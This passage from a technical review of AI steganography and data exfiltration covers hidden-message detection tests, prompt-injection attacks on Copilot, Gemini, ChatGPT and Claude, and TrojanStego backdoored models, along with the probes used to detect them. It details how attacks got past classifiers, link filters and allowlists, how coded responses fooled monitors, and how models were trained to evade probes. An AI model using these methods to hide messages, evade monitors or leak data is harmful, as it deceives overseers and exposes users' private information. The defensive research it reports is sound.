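The follow-up test also examined whether a sender could find the weak channel by trial and error. Each sender had four attempts. After each attempt, the sender learned whether the defence had flagged and altered the response and whether the message had arrived intact, but only the message's arrival could affect the next attempt. Half the senders started with the token-rank channel and half with synonyms. The defence used the sensitive setting.

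Senders who repeated the same attempt got a total of 10 bits through per round across all 48 responses. Senders who changed channel after a failure also got 10 bits through in the first round, but 19 in each later round. Those who changed the code but stayed in the same channel reached only 12 bits by the last round. Every bit that got through was encoded in synonyms.

The difference between 19 and 10 bits was not statistically significant after Dimgba and Williams corrected for multiple comparisons. The gain came from only six of the 48 responses, and the detectors had already seen most of these texts in training. The direction of the effect is still easy to believe, because the defence stopped every token-rank message and left synonyms as the only working channel. The size of the effect in other settings is unknown.

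Dimgba and Williams also tried randomising the rewriter's word choices so that a sender could not learn to predict them. This did not help, as switching senders got 20 bits through instead of 19. When the random rewriter ran three times on every response, seven of the 104 synonym messages survived at least one of the three rewrites, compared with one for the fixed rewriter. Randomness may therefore help a sender who can resend a message, since each attempt is a new chance of getting through.

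### How far the results carry

StegoGuard-LM is a pilot study with small models. A larger rewriter might preserve facts better, and larger models in the detector might detect odd wording that the small ones miss. The experiment ran entirely offline on stored texts, so it gives no figures for delay or computing load in a live service.

The synonym messages were only one to four bits long. A longer message would need more substitutions and would probably be easier to detect, so the failure of the cautious setting applies to very small messages. But a sender could leak a 128-bit encryption key in 64 responses at two bits each, and a detector that judges each response separately would not combine evidence across them.

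In other respects, the test favoured the detector. Dimgba and Williams did not check whether the texts with hidden messages looked natural, and they acknowledge that clumsy wording may have helped the detector. They also left out schemes that preserve the model's own word probabilities, which leave nothing for a text-only detector to find. The detector had also trained on examples of the same encodings it was tested on.

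### Encodings the detector has never seen

A defender will rarely have samples of a sender's encoding, so a detector might have to handle familiar encodings in unfamiliar text, or encodings it was not trained on. *Stego Battlefield* (2026), a benchmark for messages hidden in images, tests these two cases separately. Dimgba and Williams tested new topics but not new encodings. For text in general, the evidence on how well detectors handle new encodings is mostly indirect.

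The standard tests for text detectors are also poorly suited to language models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 detection methods and found only five that could be adapted to large language models. One of these prompts ChatGPT with up to 32 labelled examples and a new sentence to judge. Another combines a language model with a database of common-sense facts to look for logical inconsistencies. Most of the 60 methods were tested on some combination of film reviews, tweets and news articles, in collections dating from 2009 to 2017.

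The clean examples are usually sentences from these collections, and a model continues their opening words to produce the examples with hidden messages. A detector can then score well just by telling human writing from machine writing, which doesn't help an operator whose clean responses also come from a model. Yan and colleagues add that accuracy and F1, two of the most common measures, suit only test sets with roughly equal numbers of clean and message-carrying texts. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of messages caught. In the StegoGuard-LM test, for example, the full detector's F1 was 0.89, but a detector that flagged every text would have scored 0.86 because three quarters of the texts contained a message.

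One way to avoid training on particular encodings is to ask a general-purpose model whether a response looks suspicious. Tailor and colleagues had monitors rate responses from 0 to 10 without telling them the code or the message. The results varied widely, even among texts by one model following one instruction. The monitor's AUROC was 0.98 when Gemini 3.5 Flash hid binary messages in patterns of word length, but 0.72 when it hid them in the first letters of words. The two groups of texts answered somewhat different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

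Synonyms were again hard to catch. For responses with four coded word choices, the AUROC was 0.28 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.36 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.28 for Gemini. Messages spelled out in the first letters of sentences were sometimes even harder, with an AUROC as low as 0.22 for GPT-5.4 mini. Values below 0.5 mean that the monitors usually rated the coded responses as *less* suspicious than clean ones. Gemini's synonym-coded responses averaged a rating of 0.5, against 2.5 for its clean responses. One possible reason is that the instructions to look normal to a monitor made the models' writing blander. Each model was also judging its own output, and the clean responses did not answer the same questions as the coded ones, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Reversing the scale would not fix the monitor, because it would then flag the most ordinary-looking responses.

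According to *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026), a low suspicion rating shows only that the text looks normal to a strong model that has not been told the code. A monitor given a description of the code could read some of the messages directly, including those hidden in formatting. This suggests that defenders who learn of a new code should add its description to the monitor's instructions, though this will not help against undiscovered codes.

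Writing a separate check for each known code has a similar weakness, because models do not always encode messages in the expected way. Tailor and colleagues first checked for the obvious form of each code they had assigned, and confirmed hidden messages in 3,331 of 7,200 texts. After studying the texts, they wrote six more checks and found messages in another 706, nearly all of them written by Gemini. These messages were hidden in patterns of word lengths and initial letters that the instructions had never mentioned. The new checks found no matches in 1,500 texts with unrelated messages, so the additional matches are unlikely to be coincidence. However, the researchers knew which message to look for, and a real defender would not.

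Even training a detector on the right encoding is not enough against the strongest encoders. In *STEALTH* (2026), detectors trained on the output of a scheme that preserves the model's probabilities had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.52. *HiTMS* (2026) reports scores around 0.5 for five detectors on text from Gemma 3 4B. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, trained detectors were right about half the time, and human judges also struggled. These results all come from researchers who were presenting their own encoders and had little incentive to build the best possible detector, but the results agree with the theory.

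Flaws in the software can still reveal such a sender. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, and rounding can make a supposedly secure scheme incapable of producing very rare tokens. Cao, Wang and Hu published a test for these missing tokens in 2026. A defender needs a large body of text to run it, because rare tokens are scarce in honest output too. The test can show that a source is suspect, but not which of its responses to rewrite.

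Anwar and colleagues proposed comparing what a suspected receiver and a trusted reader can get from a text, which does not require knowing the encoding. In their loan experiment, they trained the trusted reader only on clean summaries, and the comparison revealed the hidden signal for all six ways of encoding nationality, including those that survived paraphrasing. However, an operator screening responses to anonymous users cannot make this comparison because it has no receiver to test.

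## Invisible characters and links: what application providers fixed

In the StegoGuard-LM test, the detector performed poorly on synonyms, but a fixed rule stopped every message hidden in invisible characters. Researchers have used those characters, together with links and images, to extract private data from commercial assistants. Application providers have had to close these channels in live products since 2023.

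### How an outsider gets data out of an assistant

Without access to the model or the victim's account, the attacker in these cases writes instructions into something the assistant will later read, such as an email, shared document or web page. The application puts that text into the same prompt as the user's request, and the model may follow the attacker's instructions as if the user had written them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, lists it among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerability reports it receives.

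The instructions tell the assistant to find something private and put it where the attacker can collect it. A web address works well for this because it can contain extra text after the site's name, which the site's owner can read in the server logs. If the assistant writes a link with a password in the address, the attacker receives the password when the user clicks. If it writes an image instead, the user's browser requests the picture as soon as the answer appears, without a click.

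Invisible characters can hide a message from the user. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a block of "tag" characters that mirror English letters, digits and punctuation. Almost no font displays them, but several leading models process them as normal text and follow instructions written in them, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026). Many other characters are also invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters and found that 130 had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a spreadsheet file.

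This channel can carry far more data than word choice can. Each tag character stands for a whole letter, so a single link can hold the text of an email.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office work that can search a user's emails and files. The security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on it in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* (2024). He sent an email containing instructions. When the user asked Copilot about that email, Copilot searched for other messages without asking permission and copied their contents into a link as invisible tag characters. The link looked like a short, ordinary address, but clicking it sent the hidden text to Rehberger's server. His demonstrations took sales figures and login codes for the messaging service Slack.

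Rehberger first reported the hidden characters on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report a day later as low severity. On 10 February he filed a second report that demonstrated the whole attack, and Microsoft opened an internal case within three days. It later asked for time until the end of May, and was still working on the fix in mid-May. By 2 July the attack had stopped working, a little under five months after the second report.

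Rehberger recommended that Copilot stop displaying tag characters, showing clickable links and searching for more data on its own. He saw that links no longer appeared, but Microsoft did not answer when he asked what it had changed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Microsoft removed the characters or only the links that carried them.

### EchoLeak, 2025

The next attack on Copilot did not need the user to click anything. Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, found it in January 2025, and Ravia (2025), who heads the group, described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. An outsider sent one long email disguised as a guide to several office topics, such as staff leave and induction. When the user later asked Copilot about one of these topics, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. It could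 then leak anything in its prompt, including the chat history and any emails, files and Teams messages it had fetched.

Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and Ravia explains how each one failed:

- A classifier screened incoming text for instructions aimed at the assistant. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI.
- A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. Markdown, the simple formatting code that chat applications turn into links and images, allows several ways of writing them, and the filter did not recognise all of them.
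- A Content Security Policy, which is a list of the sites a page may load things from, stopped the browser from contacting the attacker. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address given to it. The browser contacted Microsoft, and Microsoft contacted the attacker.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the answer did not show where the instructions had come from.

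Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers that had used it. The company finished the fix on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June.

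The details of this fix are also incomplete, since *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) relies only on public information. The paper describes changes that strip images and the overlooked style of link from external content, and options that restrict Copilot's use of external messages in some contexts.

### Why fixed rules help

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The classifier that EchoLeak evaded is probabilistic. Blocking all outside images on a page is deterministic, because the rule applies whether or not an image's address contains a stolen password. The rule has no threshold to set, and it works equally well whether one response in ten or one in a million hides something. The drawback, which the provider can predict, is that the page can no longer show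 outside images.

A fixed rule's guarantee covers only the route that the rule closes. EchoLeak bypassed a link filter that was a fixed rule, because the filter did not cover every way of writing a link.

Reddy and Gujral mapped eight defences against the steps of the attack. They expect the leak to fail where the provider controls which addresses the application can contact, or where a person must approve outside content. They expect neither marking outside text as untrusted nor scanning outgoing text for secrets to be enough alone. Their assessment is theoretical, since they did not reproduce the attack.

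### Removing invisible characters

*Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), includes sample code for removing tag characters. A single pass can leave some behind because Java stores each tag character as two halves, and an attacker can place one pair inside another. Deleting the inner pair joins the outer halves into a new tag character. The AWS code therefore deletes stray halves and repeats the process until the text stops changing.

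That code stops hidden instructions by cleaning text before it reaches the model. A provider must also clean the model's responses to stop hidden data from leaving. Cleaning the input does not end prompt injection, because an attacker can write the instructions in plain text, as in the EchoLeak email.

The provider must also decide which characters to remove. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), a test of whether models read invisible instructions, used tag characters in one version and two "zero-width" characters in another. A filter that removes only tag characters would miss the second version.

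But removing every invisible character damages legitimate text. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner to keep neighbouring letters from connecting, for example after the prefix *mi-* in many verbs. A service that deleted it would misspell common words in its Persian answers. The zero-width joiner combines separate emoji into one, and without it a family appears as a row of individual people. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales use tag characters to spell out the region. AWS warns that models may interpret them as plain black flags once a filter has removed the tags, but considers this a minor loss for most businesses.

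A more careful filter could keep the non-joiner only between Persian letters, the joiner only within recognised emoji, and tags only within those three flags. A sender might still hide a few bits by including or omitting the non-joiner where writers differ on whether to use it, but could no longer hide a whole email.

### Refusing to load remote images

Two days after EchoLeak became public, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explained that its Gemini assistant does not display images from external addresses, so EchoLeak's image route would not work there. This also means users don't see images from the web in their answers. Fetching each image through the provider's own server would not be enough to restore them safely, because the request would still deliver the address to the attacker, as the Teams service's request did in EchoLeak.

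The rule also has to apply everywhere an answer might appear. Messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack often fetch a linked page to show a preview of it. The security company PromptArmor points out that this fetch sends the same request as a click, so an assistant that answers through such an app can leak data as soon as it posts a link.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a related flaw in May 2026, one of many that the software developer Simon Willison has collected on his blog (Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*). The agent could send email to the user's own inbox without approval, and these messages could contain external images that loaded when the user opened them. The requests for these images could give an attacker download links to the user's files.

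### Allowing only approved destinations

Blocking every link would make an assistant much less useful, so many providers allow links to trusted sites. The difficulty is that a trusted site may pass data on to a stranger. Willison gives several examples:

- Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired. In 2025, researchers registered it themselves and received customer data. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped its agent from writing links to untrusted sites.
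- The email application Superhuman allowed images from Google's document site. That site also hosts Google Forms, which can save data sent in an address, so an attacker could collect emails in a form. Superhuman had fixed this by January 2026.
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers. The same month, researchers showed that an attacker could make it upload the user's files there, into the attacker's account.

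OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site, partly because trusted sites can redirect visitors elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), ChatGPT can automatically open an address only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already seen it in public. An address that the model made up to hold a user's password would not be in the crawler's index.

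An attacker can still send information through the agent's choice of public addresses. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger describes a site with 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. Each visit carries log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, so a six-digit login code takes six visits. With a thousand pages, it would take two. Rehberger suggests either blocking the agent from opening the same address twice in a session or giving it a stored copy of the page. Either measure would make repeated characters harder to send but would not close the channel.

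A similar method worked against Claude in 2026. Anthropic let Claude's web tool open addresses that the user had typed, addresses that a search had returned, and links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by following links letter by letter. Willison reported in July that this revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic told Paul it had already found the flaw itself, and it stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

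Some leaks don't require a URL that contains data. Microsoft notes that an assistant can reveal one bit by either using a tool or not, if the attacker can observe the effect.

### Showing the user the full address

When a link fails OpenAI's check, ChatGPT either tries a different site or shows the address with a warning that the link may share information from the conversation. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the user may also see the specific information that would be sent. The warning lets people open unfamiliar pages when they have a reason to.

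A warning protects users only if they can read what it displays. In the 2024 Copilot attack, the address looked harmless because the stolen data in it was written in invisible characters, so a warning has to show such characters as visible codes. Encoded data may still look like the meaningless strings in many ordinary addresses. OpenAI also warns that frequent alerts teach people to click through them.

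Exceptions for familiar sites weaken the warning further. Google's programming tool Colab shows a confirmation page before it opens a link, but Embrace The Red found that it skips this page for Google's own domains. The Superhuman leak went through one of those domains.

### Which reports vendors accepted

Vendors have responded very differently to similar reports, and the same vendor has sometimes changed its answer.

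| Product and channel | Report | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, images | 2023 | Microsoft blocked image loading in May 2023 |
| ChatGPT, images | early 2023 | OpenAI added a partial check in December 2023 and extended it around August 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, invisible text in links | January 2024 | Microsoft first rated it low severity; the attack had stopped working by July 2024 |
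| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | January 2025 | Microsoft fixed it by May 2025 |
| Gemini, invisible text in input | 2025 | Google declined to fix it |
| Gemini, clickable links | October 2025 | Google declined after four days |
| Copilot Chat, images | October 2025 | Microsoft declined after 20 days |

Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail reported the invisible-text problem in Gemini. He showed that a calendar invitation could display an ordinary title to the user while Gemini read additional hidden text. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google classed this as social engineering, meaning an attack that works by deceiving a person, and left users responsible for avoiding it. Users can hardly guard against text that their screens do not show, though Google's argument has some merit, because hidden text alone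 sends nothing out and an attacker could give the same instructions in visible words. Microsoft had also treated invisible characters as minor in 2024, until Rehberger combined them with a link.

Google could have fixed this vulnerability in Gemini but chose not to. In FireTail's tests, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, but ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) describes a later variant that hides the instructions inside an emoji, so a human reviewer sees only a smiling face.

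Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* reproduces the two later refusals, which concerned links and images. Google marked the link report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and judged the risk too low to track as a security bug. Gemini removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as dangerous, but Checkmarx points out that an attacker can register a new domain that the service has not yet flagged.

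In the image report, Checkmarx made Copilot Chat leak a secret access key in a programming environment. Microsoft replied that the attack needed several unusual actions by the user, did not work reliably and came with warnings, and that it expects users in such environments to review the code they run. The channel was essentially the same as in EchoLeak, which Microsoft had rated critical. The main difference was how the attacker's text reached the assistant. In EchoLeak anyone could email it to the victim, but here Copilot Chat had to consult a page the attacker controlled.

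OpenAI's slower response did not cover all of its products. Rehberger found that the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone lacked the check OpenAI introduced in December 2023, and he warns that individual development teams may still fail to adopt the newer version.

A customer cannot always make up for such a gap. In the 2025 ShadowLeak attack, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search the user's Gmail inbox and open a web address containing what it found. The agent opened it from OpenAI's servers, so the request never crossed the customer's network. The attack succeeded every time in the researchers' repeated tests. They called such threats nearly impossible for a business customer to detect, in a report quoted in The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability*. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, and its address check now covers Deep Research.

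## Downloaded models trained to leak: TrojanStego and the search for traces inside the model

An organisation that wants to avoid leaks like ShadowLeak can download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and modify, and use it on its own computers. No outside company handles the prompts, and the organisation can disconnect the computers from the internet. But the organisation still has to trust whoever trained the model. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to hide part of the prompt in ordinary-looking answers.

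### The attack and how much it leaked

In the TrojanStego scenario, an attacker fine-tunes a popular model to leak and uploads it to a model hub such as Hugging Face, presenting it as a tool for summarising documents or answering email. A company downloads the model and uses it on internal files. To collect the leaked data, the attacker reads the company's published reports, or sends it a harmless email and waits for the reply. Unlike the attackers in the Copilot cases, this attacker doesn't need to get instructions into the prompt. The model has a standard architecture and needs no unusual code. Meier and colleagues knew of no deployed model that leaks in this way, only the ones they had made.

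The TrojanStego models hide one bit in each token. The vocabulary has two halves, one standing for 0 and the other for 1, and the model picks each token from the half that matches the next bit of the secret. Anyone who knows how the vocabulary is divided can read the secret from the text alone.

Each secret was four lowercase letters, written as 32 bits. On the kinds of prompt used in training, a single answer revealed the whole secret 87.4% of the time for Llama 8B and 78.0% for Ministral 8B. An attacker who took a majority vote on each bit across three answers containing the same secret could raise these rates to 100% and 97%. On unfamiliar prompts, a single answer revealed the secret 56% to 60% of the time.

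Real secrets would be harder to steal than these test secrets. Four lowercase letters have only 456,976 combinations, or about 19 bits of information, and the prompt always labelled them with a word such as "Key". When Meier and colleagues buried the secret in a longer passage, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71%. If errors were independent, all 32 bits would then be right about once in 60,000 answers. The models also leaked secrets of 40 to 64 bits less accurately, with 80% to 89% of bits correct, but they had trained only on 32-bit secrets and could probably learn longer ones.

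### Human readers and benchmark scores

Meier and colleagues asked three annotators, all employees of their research group, to identify answers from the tampered models. They told the annotators that some answers came from compromised models and might contain unusual word choices or less natural phrasing. The annotators judged 200 single answers, half of them from tampered models, and 100 pairs in which one answer came from a tampered model. The table shows how often their majority vote was right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

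| | Llama 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 79% | 80% |
| Pairs | 91% | 86% |

The annotators reported odd spellings and capital letters, which appeared when the natural next token was in the wrong half of the vocabulary. Dimgba and Williams's token-rank messages had similar flaws. The tampered models also tended to write shorter answers than the originals, averaging 147 tokens against 235 for Llama and 70 against 176 for Ministral. This difference in length may have helped the annotators judge the pairs. An attacker with more computing power could remove it by training on longer examples.

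These results cast some doubt on the claim in the paper's abstract that the models can evade human detection. Meier and colleagues fairly object that real users would not know an answer might be compromised, but the study did not test unwarned readers. The results do suggest that a warned organisation could learn something by reading a sample of answers, since it has to judge the model as a whole rather than each answer separately. If reviewers were right 80% of the time on clean and tampered answers alike, and their errors were independent, a majority verdict over 20 answers would be right more than 99% of the time.

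Lower benchmark scores were another warning sign. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about the form of its answer, the score fell by 19.4% for Llama and 55.3% for Ministral. Meier and colleagues suggest that strict formatting rules leave the model few suitable tokens, and the code rules out some of those. The losses were smaller on other tests. Llama's scores fell by 11.3% on two collections of knowledge and reasoning questions and held steady on two others.

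Tampered models built later were harder to spot this way. In the study that introduced the probes described earlier, Westphal and colleagues added ordinary instruction-following examples to the training. For models trained with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, the average drop in score across four general benchmarks shrank from 9–19 percentage points to 3–7. The models leaked about as well as before. Tasks that require exact symbols or formats still tend to suffer more than open-ended writing, so a defender should include them when comparing a downloaded model with its original. Poor scores are only a reason to look further, because clumsy but innocent fine-tuning can also lower them.

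### Rewriting the answers and retraining the model

Meier and colleagues argue from how the code works that paraphrasing is an effective defence, but they did not run a paraphraser on the tampered models' answers. A replacement token has a one-in-two chance of falling in the wrong half of the vocabulary, which flips a bit. If an editor replaced half the tokens without moving the others, a quarter of the bits would be wrong on average, and a 32-bit secret would arrive intact about once in 10,000 attempts. Inserting or deleting a token does more damage, because every later token then lines up with the wrong bit.

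TrojanStego did test whether a secret could survive lighter editing. The models repeat the secret as the answer continues, so the attacker can ignore an altered opening and read a later copy. Llama got 97.8% of the bits right in the second block of 32 tokens and 96.1% in the third, while Ministral got 88.8% and 81.4%. A press officer who rewrites the first paragraph of a report may therefore leave a readable copy further down. To be safe, the organisation would have to reword the whole text, leaving no run of about 32 tokens untouched.

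The other defence was to train the model further on clean data. After about 1,500 clean examples, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 65%, and no secret came through intact. After 7,000 examples, the share was 50% for both models, the same as guessing. This defence needs far less data than the attack, which used 405,181 examples.

A defender should not stop at 1,500 clean examples. At 65% accuracy, an attacker who collected around 75 copies of the same secret could usually recover all of it by majority vote if the errors were random. The test also somewhat favoured the defender, because the clean examples came from the same collection of instructions as the attack's. An organisation cleaning an unfamiliar model would not know which prompts the attacker had trained on. Retraining might also weaken the specialised skill the organisation chose the model for.

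A more serious concern is that these models had no protection against retraining. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular phrase or situation sets off, can be built to resist it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several rounds of clean fine-tuning made ordinary backdoors 50% to 70% less effective, while a backdoor they had designed to persist kept more than 99% of its effect. These backdoors produced fixed responses to a trigger and did not hide messages, so it is unclear whether a leaking model could resist cleaning as well. But the TrojanStego result alone does not justify assuming that 7,000 examples will clean any suspicious model.

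### Why output statistics are a poor test

Cachin's comparison needs a cover distribution, and nobody has one for a fine-tuned model from a stranger. The defender may have the original model, but any fine-tuning shifts the output statistics, so a measured difference confirms only that someone changed the model.

Westphal and colleagues also calculated how small the change caused by a hidden message can be. Suppose the original model gives the most likely next word a probability of 50% and the second most likely 30%, and the code requires the second. Moving both to about 40% makes them equally likely, and any further shift puts the second word ahead. The relative entropy between the old and new probabilities is about 0.04 bits. With a one-bit code, the most likely word is already in the correct half of the vocabulary about half the time, so the average is closer to 0.02 bits per token, far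 below what Westphal and colleagues expect from ordinary fine-tuning.

They apply the same example to a code that hides ten bits per token, which is less convincing because such a code divides the vocabulary into 1,024 groups, and the required group would rarely contain the model's second choice. The real models also changed more than the theoretical minimum, though Westphal and colleagues judged that most stayed within the range seen after heavy fine-tuning. The clearest exception was Ministral after full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, because its text became noticeably less coherent.

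A defender could instead plant known secrets in prompts and try to learn the code from the answers. Classifiers trained on labelled examples recovered the original TrojanStego secrets perfectly. Westphal and colleagues then built codes that depend on a secret key, which made the secrets much harder to recover. They describe detection from outputs alone as an open problem.

### Reading the secret from the activations

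Before a model writes a token, it passes the text through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, 4,096 of them per token in Llama 8B. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. To estimate whether a hidden bit is 1, it computes

P(bit = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w is the list of learned weights and b is a constant. Because a probe does so little computation of its own, it succeeds only if the model has already made the information easy to read.

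Unlike a clean model, a leaking model needs to keep track of the password in its prompt while it writes a short story, because the password determines which word comes next. Westphal and colleagues had each leaking model write 1,000 short answers, each with a different secret planted in the prompt. They trained probes on 800 of the answers and tested them on the other 200, then repeated the process with the original model.

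They tried two kinds of probe. The first required the defender to have worked out the code and be able to label every hidden bit. In the final layer, these probes usually got 95% to 100% of the bits right for the tampered models, compared with about 60% for the originals. With the second kind, which did not require the code, they tried to reconstruct a numerical representation of the secret from the activations across the whole answer. The gap between tampered and original models was smaller but appeared in every case in the main test. It was less clear for the fully fine-tuned Ministral. Adding ordinary examples to the training did not remove the gap.

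The code-free reconstruction probe also did better in a control experiment, in which the models scrambled the secret so thoroughly that nobody could decode it from the text. Probes for individual bits detected the tampering in only three of eight cases, while the reconstruction probe found more of the secret in the tampered models than in the originals in every case except the fully fine-tuned Ministral. This suggests that a defender can detect that a model is carrying a secret forward without being able to decode the secret from its text.

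### What a defender needs to use a probe

Probing requires access to the model's activations. An organisation that runs a downloaded model has that access, but a customer who uses a model on someone else's servers does not.

The defender also needs a trusted model for comparison. The secret is in the prompt, so even a clean model's activations contain some trace of it, and a probe score by itself is weak evidence of tampering. Westphal and colleagues had the exact original of each tampered model. An attacker who publishes a model could name the wrong original or refuse to name one.

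Even the right original model is an imperfect benchmark, because the suspect model has had further training. Fine-tuning a model to quote accurately from long documents, for instance, might also make details of the prompt easier to read from its activations. Before relying on a probe, a defender would want to know how it scores a range of benign fine-tuned models, because it could have the same weakness as output statistics.

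Finally, the defender has to guess what the model leaks. The test prompts contained instructions that the tampered models had not seen in training, but they presented the secret in the same format and with the same label as in training. If an attacker has trained a model to leak only bank account numbers, a defender who plants four-letter passwords might find nothing. An organisation could plant fake versions of whatever it most needs to protect, such as client names, prices or login details, and run a separate test for each. A clean result would apply only to the types of secret and the formats tested.

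### Models trained to defeat the probe

An attacker who knows about probes can train a model to avoid them. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Now You (Still) See Me*, using five open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each secret was any four keyboard characters, which gives about 81 million possibilities. Besides the linear probe, they used a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns. They set the detection threshold to give 5% false positives on the original models, and flagged a model only if its score exceeded the threshold at every layer they examined.

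Before the models were trained to evade probes, the linear probe missed one of the five tampered models and the neural network missed a different one, so together they caught all five. After that training, neither probe caught any. The models still leaked 58% to 79% of secrets exactly, and their average benchmark scores were 1 to 8 percentage points below the originals. The evasion training did not use the neural network, so the evasion was not specific to one probe.

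The strict rule for flagging a model made evasion easier, because a model that looked normal at a single layer was not flagged. Flagging models with even one unusual layer might have caught some of these models, but with more false alarms. Westphal and colleagues chose the stricter rule because wrongly flagging benign fine-tuned models is harmful.

They then restored detection by changing the test prompts. Their analysis suggested that the evasive models mix the secret with incidental details of a prompt's wording, so a probe that sees prompts in many styles cannot easily separate the two. If every prompt follows the same sentence pattern, such as "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", the wording hardly varies and a probe can read the secret again. With enough of these prompts in the test, both probes distinguished all five evasive models from their originals. The models were still leaking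 52% to 77% of secrets exactly, so the new prompts had not stopped the leaking.

A defender who already uses probes can make this improvement just by changing the set of prompts. But the five models had not been trained against prompts of this kind, and an attacker who expected such prompts might find another way to hide the secret. Westphal and colleagues warn against treating probes as a complete defence.

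Probes can also monitor a model while it works. In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary models that followed an attacker's instructions to encode confidential data, as in the prompt injection cases. They trained a probe on eight kinds of encoding and tested it on a ninth. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.975 to 1.000 across eight models, so it did not need training on the exact encoding used. In 126 simulated agent tasks, their monitor scored 0.918, against 0.518 for a detector that used only the output.

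The monitor flagged none of the harmless encoding requests on Qwen-7B, 18.8% on Mistral-7B and all of them on Phi-3.5. The attackers in *MIRAGE* could change the prompt but not the weights, and every attack that hid the signal also ruined the encoded message. The evasive models in *Now You (Still) See Me* show that an attacker who controls the training can do better, so the *MIRAGE* results offer little reassurance about a model from an unknown publisher.

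### Screening a model before use

A TrojanStego model would pass a malware scan, because its weights are just numbers and it runs on standard software. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes harmful code packed into a model's files, which may run as soon as someone loads the model, from harmful behaviour learned in the weights. Ordinary security software can look for the code, but not the learned behaviour.

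Microsoft built a second scanner for backdoors in the weights. It gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out phrases that might be triggers, and checks whether they have unusual effects on the model's attention and output. The defender does not need to know the trigger or the behaviour beforehand. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%.

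This scanner is poorly suited to detecting a model that leaks through its wording. It works best when a trigger always produces the same response, because that makes the output much less random, but a leaking model's answer changes with the question and the secret. The scanner might still recover some of the attacker's training examples, which would be revealing if they all contained a labelled password. Microsoft did not test it on this kind of attack, and recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

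*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that may remove the need for a trusted original. The defender takes a public model that is assumed to be clean, possibly from a different family, and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This model learns the suspect's everyday behaviour but gets no examples of a rare hidden one. The defender then runs a wider set of prompts through both models and reads the prompts on which the models differ most.

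In eight models with backdoors, prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts on one of the two measures. A defender who does not know the trigger is more likely to have prompts that only resemble it. Those scored between 0.5 and 33 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and the weakest of these signals would be easy to overlook.

The method has not been tested on a model that leaks secrets. It might work if the model hides information only when the prompt contains a particular label, since ordinary prompts would seldom contain it. If the model hid information in every answer, the copy would be trained on that behaviour throughout and could learn to reproduce it, and the difference between the two would disappear.

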